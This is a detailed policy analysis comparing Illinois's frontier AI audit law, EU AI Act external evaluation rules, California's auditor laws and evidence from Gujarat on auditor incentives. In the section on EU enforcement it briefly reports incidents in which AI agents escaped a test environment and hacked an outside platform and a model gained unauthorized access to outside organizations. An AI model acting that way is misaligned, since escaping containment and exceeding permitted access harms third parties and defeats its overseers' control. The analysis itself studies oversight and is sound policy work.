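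Whether "materials" include the model is also debatable. An auditor checking compliance will usually need test records, approval memos and security logs more than the model. But if a framework promised that a safeguard would be active in the released product, trying the product might be the simplest way to check.

The developer may impose security protocols on the auditor to protect trade secrets, other confidential business information, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Examples in the Act include restricting note-taking and copying, forbidding the auditor to keep or remove materials, requiring review on the developer's premises, and requiring confidentiality. Latham & Watkins suggests that companies adapt their existing rules for outsiders who handle model weights or try to break a model's safeguards.

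These precautions are reasonable because a complete description of how a company protects its model weights would be valuable to a thief, and an auditing firm's files might be easier to steal than the developer's. But an auditor who can't take useful notes will struggle to explain later how it reached its conclusions. Legislators evidently expected auditors to keep some records, because another clause exempts their "work papers, notes, or derivative documents" from public-records requests when the state holds copies. The Act doesn't specify when a security protocol becomes an obstruction, so an auditor would have to rely on its general right to the materials it reasonably needs.

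The Act also leaves unclear what an auditor can do if it finds an urgent problem. The whistleblower section protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents but does not mention outside auditors, and Section 10(d) does not require the auditor to alert the state. If an auditor found that a company had skipped a required test on a model already in use, confidentiality terms might keep the auditor from telling officials before the report was finished.

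### The report and who sees it

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation and the rationale for each, and any recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior people to carry out its duties and given them enough authority
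- the names of the people involved in the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
- the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed
- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results

The terms "substantially" and "material" leave the auditor considerable discretion. Publishing a transparency report a day late would probably not change the overall finding. Releasing a model without a promised safety test probably should change it, but the Act has no scale for ranking deviations.

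The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part of the audit, because it covers how the company is run throughout the year. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to look for clear lines of responsibility. Its examples include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight of catastrophic risk, a documented way to escalate incidents and regular internal reviews.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions." It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer writes the summary and makes the redactions. The Act's ban on misleading statements applies to the summary, and the developer must explain its redactions as it does in its other published documents. The following year's auditor could check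 whether the redactions were justified.

State officials don't automatically see more of the audit report than the public does. They can request access to it, but still "with redactions," including those that protect trade secrets and cybersecurity. The RAISE Act, as first passed, would have given New York's attorney general a stronger right to see safety protocols. However, Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators must have thought officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps in an investigation.

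The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years." If this means any frontier model, a company that always has one on the market could never discard a report. If it means the models that the audit covered, the period would end five years after the last of them was withdrawn. Under either reading, the retention clause covers only the report, and the developer may forbid the auditor to keep materials, so an investigator who doubted a finding six years later might have little evidence to test it against.

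### When the first audits are due

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. It begins on 1 January 2028 for companies that first qualify on or before 3 October 2027, and on 29 February 2028 for a company that first qualifies on 1 December 2027.

Few companies are likely to qualify in December. The $500 million test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a growing frontier developer would normally qualify on 1 January. One whose revenue first exceeded $500 million in 2027 would qualify on 1 January 2028, and its duty would begin on 31 March. To qualify on 1 December 2027, a company would most likely need to have earned more than $500 million in 2026 and to start training its first frontier model that day.

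From the applicable date, the developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit or delivering the report. The 30-day publication period starts only when the developer receives the report. It is also unclear whether a developer must have an auditor under contract on the first day or may hire one later in the first year. The public might therefore see no audit reports until 2029.

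The Act also does not specify what period the first audit should cover. The framework duty and the audit duty both begin on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that week would find almost no history of compliance with an Illinois framework. The auditor could examine a year of transparency reports and internal-use summaries, since those duties begin in 2027. It would be sensible to audit the whole of 2028 and report early in 2029, though no clause requires this. A company that qualifies later in 2028 needs a framework at once but has 90 days before its audit duty starts.

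Published accounts disagree about which duties besides the audit begin in 2028. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only its framework and audit clauses start later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes these two stages correctly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the right date for frameworks and audits, but its list of 2027 duties includes only the disclosure statement and the whistleblower protections, omitting transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that "many substantive compliance obligations" begin in 2028, but only two clauses, though important ones, start then. Dougherty dates the entire law to 2028, and da Costa, in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, gives the same year for 72-hour incident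 reporting. Companies that relied on either would start reporting incidents a year late.

### Whether a vague framework can pass

Auditors judge a developer against a framework the developer wrote itself, so a developer could protect itself by promising very little. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights is concerned about wording such as "we may also solicit external expert input." An auditor would have to report that a company complied with this wording even if the company never consulted an expert.

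SB 315 has no clause that directly prevents developers from writing vague protocols. New York's draft required detailed protocols and California's required auditors to point out vague ones, but Illinois adopted the audit without either safeguard.

Some of the Act's other requirements help when a framework is vague. The auditor must check that the framework describes how the developer approaches all ten required subjects, so a company can't omit its risk thresholds or its plans for securing model weights, though it can still describe them loosely. The assessment of internal controls is harder to avoid, because the auditor must make it however the framework is worded. A company with a vague framework and no executive in charge of safety should still receive an unfavorable report.

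The report must also explain the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. An attentive reader may notice if the auditor had little to examine, provided the redactions leave enough of the explanation. The Act's list of contents is a minimum, so the auditor may add that a commitment was too vague to test, although it is less certain that an auditor would volunteer this criticism of a client.

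A company with a precise framework would also find it awkward to weaken the framework just before an audit, because it would have to publish and justify any material change. If it replaced "we will test every model" with "we may test models", critics could compare the two versions, but the auditor would judge the company's conduct after the change against the weaker promise.

The audit could add to company lawyers' existing incentive to prefer vague wording. A company that commits to twenty specific tests gives the auditor far more opportunities to find a deviation than one that promises "appropriate testing." The company must publish any deviation the auditor finds unless it can justify a redaction. But the Act requires only substantial compliance and lets the report explain why a deviation occurred, so a careful company need not fear every small mistake.

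The objection therefore largely holds for the framework half of the audit, but it is weaker for the rest, including the internal controls and the duties that legislators defined themselves. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recommends that the state agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, and that other states set substantive standards for frameworks. The agency could issue the guidance before 2028, but higher standards in Illinois would need a new law. The agency may recommend changes to the Act in its annual report, first due by 1 January 2029, possibly before it has seen many audits.

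### What AI companies and trade groups said

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* lists both among the companies the bill covers. Their support is some evidence that large developers expect they can comply, although neither company has yet had to arrange an audit under the Act.

Anthropic gave the clearer endorsement of the audit. In a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, praised Illinois for being the first state to combine transparency requirements with "independent verification." He also said Anthropic had been the first AI lab to support the bill. In another statement, quoted by IAPP, he argued that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever" and that SB 315 set a new standard for state and federal lawmakers to consider.

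OpenAI's reasons had more to do with consistency between states. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team told a state Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that California, New York and Illinois could develop aligned rules in the meantime. Dougherty reports that she said those rules could set "a de facto national direction of travel." According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the company calls this strategy "reverse federalism."

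This argument supports the audit less than the rest of the bill, because the audit is where Illinois differs from the other two states. Niedermeyer's testimony also predates the first floor amendment to SB 315, which LegiScan dates to 11 May. After the bill passed, OpenAI's Chris Lehane praised it for setting clear expectations on "safety, transparency, incident reporting, and accountability," according to Clawdbytes' *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* (2026). "Accountability" may include audits, but he did not mention them. The evidence shows that OpenAI accepted the audit as part of a bill it liked, but gives little indication of whether it would have asked for one.

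The trade groups objected to the audit itself. Ninia Linero spoke for TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, at a committee hearing on 20 May, the day before the Senate vote. She warned that Illinois would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory limits, Dougherty reports. NetChoice, another technology trade group, called the audit an "impossible compliance obligation" on an unrealistic timetable, and argued that neither developers nor the auditing profession could meet it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, these two groups and NetChoice considered the audit premature because certified auditors, audit methods and agreed safety standards did not yet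 exist.

The center called this argument weak. It replied that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will create demand for people who can do the work. California's Assembly committee had reasoned the same way, but Illinois allowed much less time, about 18 months from the governor's signature. Latham & Watkins, which was advising companies on how to comply, also expects a shortage at first. It notes that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. It advises developers to start looking for auditors now, perhaps among firms that already audit cybersecurity.

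The trade groups' objection about standards is stronger than their objection about timing. The Act requires only that developers begin retaining auditors from 1 January 2028, and it sets no date for the first report, but NetChoice treats that day as the deadline for the necessary auditing infrastructure to exist. A shortage of auditors could still cause trouble, because the Act makes no exception for a developer that cannot find a qualified one.

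TechNet's complaint about subjective decisions and the complaint that frameworks are too easy to pass both stem from vague frameworks. If a framework promises "appropriate" testing, an auditor who accepts the company's definition of that word will almost always find compliance, while an auditor who applies a different definition makes the kind of subjective decision that TechNet fears. Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by naming the tests, the passing scores and the person who must approve a release in their frameworks, which they are free to do before the audits begin.

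## External evaluation under the European Union's rules

The European Union expects outside specialists to test the most capable AI models directly, which Illinois does not require of its auditor. The AI Act, the EU's binding law of 2024, requires developers to evaluate these models but does not specify who must do the testing. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for the companies that sign it to use outside evaluators.

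### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act's strictest rules for model developers apply to *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Systemic risk means a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws, and the EU has no revenue test that exempts smaller companies.

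The Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model in the category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, however much computation went into it. Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

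*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also requires developers of these models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The article's wording would allow a company to do all of this with its own staff.

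### Who has signed the Code, and what others must show

The Code gives companies a way to show that they meet these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signers. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with outside evaluators.

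A company that does not sign the Code of Practice must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance." Article 55 does not require those means to include an outside evaluator, so the company could argue that its internal testing is rigorous enough, and the Commission would have to decide whether it is. Even for signers, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

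### When the Code calls for an outside evaluator

Signers must carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market. The assessment always covers four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale

Signers must also look for other systemic risks. Appendix 3.5 of the Code commits them to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to evaluations by their own teams. The commitment applies to each risk separately, so an outside test of the model's knowledge of biological weapons does not excuse a company from finding an outsider to test the model's hacking skills.

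Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models, and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they will see. The Code suggests ways for evaluation teams to show expertise, such as holding a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or having worked in the field for three years. To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the company for finance, operations or management, and the company must not control its conclusions.

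The company must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards, because testing a model that refuses dangerous requests may not show what it could do without its safety training. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time. They also object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. The criticism is fair for access, since the Code lists possible kinds but lets the company decide which ones suit a given test. It is less fair for time, because the Code gives a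 figure and a company that allowed five days would have to explain why it departed from it.

After release, signers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for evaluations before release.

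### The exception for similar models

A signer does not need an outside evaluator for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must meet three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences that do not materially increase the risk
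- the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk

The exception suits a cheaper, smaller version of an existing model that scores lower on every relevant test. It could not apply to the cyberattack risk from a new flagship model that is clearly better at hacking, though it might still apply to that model's manipulation risk.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the exception as covering models "already proven comparably safe." That description is too generous, because the reference model may never have had an outside evaluation. Any model on the market before the Code was published can serve as a reference if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This weakness matters less for flagship models, since today's best models are much more capable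 than those of mid-2025.

Small improvements could be a more lasting problem, because a company could release a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, without any outside evaluation. A model assessed under the exception can apparently become a reference model once the rest of its assessment is complete and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has its report. The Code requires a wide safety margin where the comparison is uncertain, which should limit this, but it does not cap how many models can be released this way. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

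### The exception for a failed search

A signer may also go ahead without an outside evaluator if it looked for one and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must have started the search early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days, but other methods may be acceptable.

The Code does not specify what terms the company must offer evaluators. A company that offered too little time or imposed onerous confidentiality terms might find no willing evaluators and then claim the exception. The AI Office could challenge such a search under the requirement to provide adequate access and time, but only if it learned what the terms were.

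The company must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. It does not have to postpone the release. Illinois, by contrast, has no exception for a developer that cannot find a qualified auditor.

A company that relies on an exception must justify it in the *model report* that it gives the AI Office by the time of release. If the company used outside evaluators, the report must explain why it chose them, describe their access and resources, and include any available reports from them, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office receives all this without redactions, except those required by national security law. It may let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the company supplies an interim one.

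The public gets much less information, because signers publish a summary of the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether a company used an outside evaluator or relied on an exception.

### What the AI Office can do itself

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, under the Commission's current text of *Article 92*, the AI Office has been able to evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

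The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out terms for external evaluation that few private evaluators could negotiate. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and this access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

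When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert but cannot veto the choice. These rules are much stricter than Illinois's audit rules, which let the developer choose its own auditor.

*Article 101* lets the Commission fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the company intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, gives misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. The €15 million limit matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Breaking the Code is not a separate ground for a fine, so a signer that skipped an outside evaluation would face one only if the Commission concluded that it had also failed a duty under the Act, such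 as the duty to evaluate.

The Commission can also require a company to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can temporarily block a release based on an initial finding of infringement, before opening formal proceedings.

### Amendments and first enforcement steps in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Those rules cover particular uses of AI and are separate from the duties on the largest models. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which marks amended passages, marks no changes in the articles on systemic-risk classification, evaluation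 powers and fines.

The Commission explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough. Even so, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests as early as 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

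Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that the AI Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used," according to a Euronews report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission has therefore made outside evaluation part of its enforcement, although it has not published the questions.

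Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) both report a dispute over whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act's wording supports either side. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, an exclusion that could cover a model that escapes from a test. But Article 55 requires companies to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's "development." If the narrower reading prevails, the AI Office will have less power over what happens during testing, when an unreleased model may have few safeguards.

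In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was "currently assessing" their replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

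### One release under both systems

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue has signed the Code and releases a new flagship model in both Europe and Illinois in April 2028. Unless the rules change before then, the EU and Illinois will treat the release quite differently.

| | European Union, for a signer of the Code | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless an exception applies | The law requires no outside test |
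| At release | The company gives the AI Office an unredacted model report | The company publishes a transparency report, which may list "none" for outside evaluators |
| Later | Evaluators have continued access, and the company normally updates its report at least every six months | An auditor checks the company's compliance, perhaps reporting in early 2029 |
| What the public sees | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | A summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report |

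If the model could help an amateur attack a power grid, the European evaluators would have a good chance of finding out before release. If the company had skipped a safety review promised in its framework, an evaluator testing the model would probably not notice, but the Illinois auditor should find the gap in the company's records.

The EU has no equivalent of that yearly outside check. Under the Code, the company itself reviews at least once a year whether it has followed its framework, and it uses outside auditors only "as appropriate." In an open letter summarized by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has the legal powers to do this, but it would need enough staff and expertise to use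 them regularly.

Anthropic can satisfy the state laws' disclosure clauses by accurately describing METR's review of Claude Mythos 5.2, but the Code requires more. Under the Code, the review could count toward the assessment of loss of control, which includes the risk of models autonomously building better AI. For biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Anthropic would need other evaluators or a valid exception before offering the model in the EU. It would also have to tell the AI Office how much time and access METR had.

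## Who may act as an independent assessor, and who chooses and pays

Illinois lets a developer choose its own auditor without state approval. In California, Governor Newsom signed two laws about assessors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 will let the state recognize some assessors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register. Neither law requires a developer to hire an assessor. Fox-Sowell (2026) mentions "California's new audit requirements" in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, but those requirements apply to auditors.

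Both laws use the term *covered AI audit* for an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | State recognition for IVOs | A public registry of AI auditors |
| Must assessors take part? | No | Yes, to offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit |
| Main date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
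| Entry requirements | The agency will set them | Business details, any certifications and a standard operating procedure |
| May the assessed company pay? | Yes, at market rates, if payment does not depend on the result | Yes, reasonable compensation |
| Who receives reports | The agency and the Legislature, once a year, on the IVO's methods and funding | The audited company, after each audit |
| Grounds for removal | Procedures must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and other failings | Any violation of the law |

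### Recognition under SB 813

SB 813 makes the Government Operations Agency, which already oversees California's Department of Technology, responsible for recognizing independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish how an organization can apply, what criteria it must meet and how it can lose its status. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but sets no deadline for the agency to recognize its first IVO.

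An applicant must document its qualifications and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. When the agency writes its criteria, it must consider whether an IVO can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The independence wording is close to that of the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code rules out evaluators that depend on a developer for finance, operations or management, and SB 813 leaves out finance. An IVO that earned most of its income from one developer could therefore qualify if it persuaded the agency that the money did not affect its judgment.

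The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that the bill gave the agency subjects to consider but few minimum standards. The group is right that the statute does not require applicants to have a record of similar assessments, accreditation from a recognized body, or methods that others have validated, although the agency could still add all of these to its criteria.

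A recognized IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its recognition. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods and describes changes to its application information, its governance and any funding relevant to its independence. It does not have to include the IVO's findings about any developer.

In its procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's recognition, the agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, inadequate documentation and cybersecurity lapses. It must also consider conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The law has no separate ground for poor results, so repeatedly approving models that later proved dangerous would presumably fall under competence.

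The law does not require IVOs to conduct compliance audits, so a model evaluator such as METR could apparently apply to become one. The definitions make this less clear, because they describe an IVO as a kind of AI auditor and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits.

### The missing commission and the weaker legal benefit

SB 813 as enacted does not create a standards commission, though some published descriptions say it does. GovBuddy's summary describes a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, but the statute printed below it contains no such body. The summary matches an earlier version of the bill.

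According to the official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 text would have had the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. McNerney later dropped the certification scheme and the presumption, and proposed a commission that would designate IVOs. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the January 2026 version, names the advocacy group Fathom as the bill's source.

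By June the planned commission had seven members and was to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for IVOs to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to oversee standards for health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the objection and suggests adding staff or working groups. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards, and the Business Software Alliance welcomed the removal the next day. The agency must still convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

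The enacted law also gives audits some weight in court, though much less than the 2025 presumption would have. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so a jury can consider it with the other evidence but doesn't have to presume anything from it.

The Business Software Alliance complained that the bill set no clear process for deciding which standards count as "identified." It also expected companies to feel pressure to buy audits as a legal defense. The law partly addresses that concern because a developer can't be held liable solely for failing to follow a standard, but a plaintiff could still point out that the developer had no audit.

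Dropping the presumption removed developers' best reason to volunteer for certification. But it also gave them less reason to look for an organization that granted certificates easily, since a certificate that protected a company in court would have been very valuable.

### Registration under AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California must first register, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A laboratory that tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon is probably not conducting a covered audit, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls. Most model evaluators could therefore keep working without registering.

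Registration is easy, and the law requires no examination or minimum experience. Auditors provide their business details, the California laws under which they conduct audits, any certifications they hold and a description of up to 500 words. They must also submit a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards they use and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The agency will publish the information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

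The rules of conduct are stricter:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a safety process that it designed for the company.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the audited company until the audit is over.
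- Nobody may work on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they had a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. Without that rule, an auditor can sign a favorable report and start work for the developer within days.

AB 1405 requires the audit report to give the scope, results and supporting documentation, suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and describe whether the company followed its internal safety protocols. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the information and access the auditor had. Illinois requires auditors to describe what they reviewed, but not any information or access they lacked. Illinois does require a public version of the report, while AB 1405 requires the auditor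 to give it only to the company.

Auditors registered under California's AB 1405 must keep the documents that support their results for at least 10 years, but Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor from keeping any materials. An auditor using one examination to check compliance in both states would have to negotiate permission to keep records. An audit only for Illinois probably doesn't require California registration, since the AB 1405 registration form covers only California laws.

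Licensed accountants and accounting firms satisfy the independence and reporting rules if they follow their own professional standards and cover the required subjects. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Any other auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general, after written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The public can report misconduct online, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do.

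The agency may charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the program. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of that cost as $5 million to $10 million a year for the July 2025 version of the bill. If 100 auditors registered and fees covered that cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small nonprofit. The final version may cost less, though, and the law does not require the agency to recover the full cost through fees.

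California will register people for audits that SB 53 does not require. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organization, told MLex (2026) that the two laws lay the groundwork for later requirements, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit." California's statutory dates are later than 2027, although a subsequent order is meant to speed up both laws. Under the statutory dates, Illinois's audits would begin on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, a year before registration becomes compulsory.

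### Regulatory markets and Virginia's study

The idea that governments should license private bodies to oversee AI owes much to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and to Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They proposed *regulatory markets* in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They thought governments needed to attract money and talent into inventing new ways to regulate, and that a market could do this.

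In one proposed model, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators. Each company buys regulatory services from one of these regulators, which works out the technical requirements. In banking, for example, a government could set thresholds for consumers' access to credit and let private regulators decide how banks should meet them. A regulator could win clients by being cheaper or easier to work with, but it would lose its license if its clients missed the government's goals.

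Hadfield and Clark accept that their proposal depends on governments having the expertise to measure outcomes and on private regulators believing they could lose their licenses. SB 813 adopts their idea that the state should recognize competing private bodies, but the August amendments removed the planned standards, and developers don't have to buy the service. The law therefore lacks the safeguard meant to stop private regulators from competing by being lenient.

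As introduced, Virginia's SB 384 would have let organizations apply to the state's information technology agency for a license as an independent verification organization (IVO), according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The enacted law, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, only orders a legislative commission to study the idea. The commission must consider the size of the risks, whether they can be measured, existing standards and methods, other states' practices and the cost. If it favors IVOs, it must also examine whether a state agency could license them. Its deadline was 1 November 2026, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provided $25,000 for the study.

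### The Gujarat experiment

The main objection to all these arrangements is that an assessor has reason to be lenient with the company that chooses and pays it. Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result (AB 1405 does so only through its general independence rule), but auditors still have reason to be lenient because a developer can pay a critical auditor in full and hire a different one the next year.

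The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the assessor comes from industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system in 2009 and 2010 on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

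Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central fund. The auditors earned a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $960) in the first year, while plants in the old system paid 24,000 on average. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits called *back-checks*, usually within a few weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

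Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a pollution reading met the legal standard 29 percent of the time. For airborne particles, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit, compared with only 19 percent of the back-check readings (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*). The usual price of an audit was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

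The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the plant had not chosen or paid them, which is strong evidence that incentives, rather than a few dishonest firms, explained the difference. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of that improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the board.

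Gujarat's old system had safeguards similar to those in the American laws. Auditors had to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports. These rules were in some ways stricter than AB 1405's, but they did not keep the auditors honest. The board rarely used the audits for enforcement because it did not trust them, so a false report carried little risk for the auditor.

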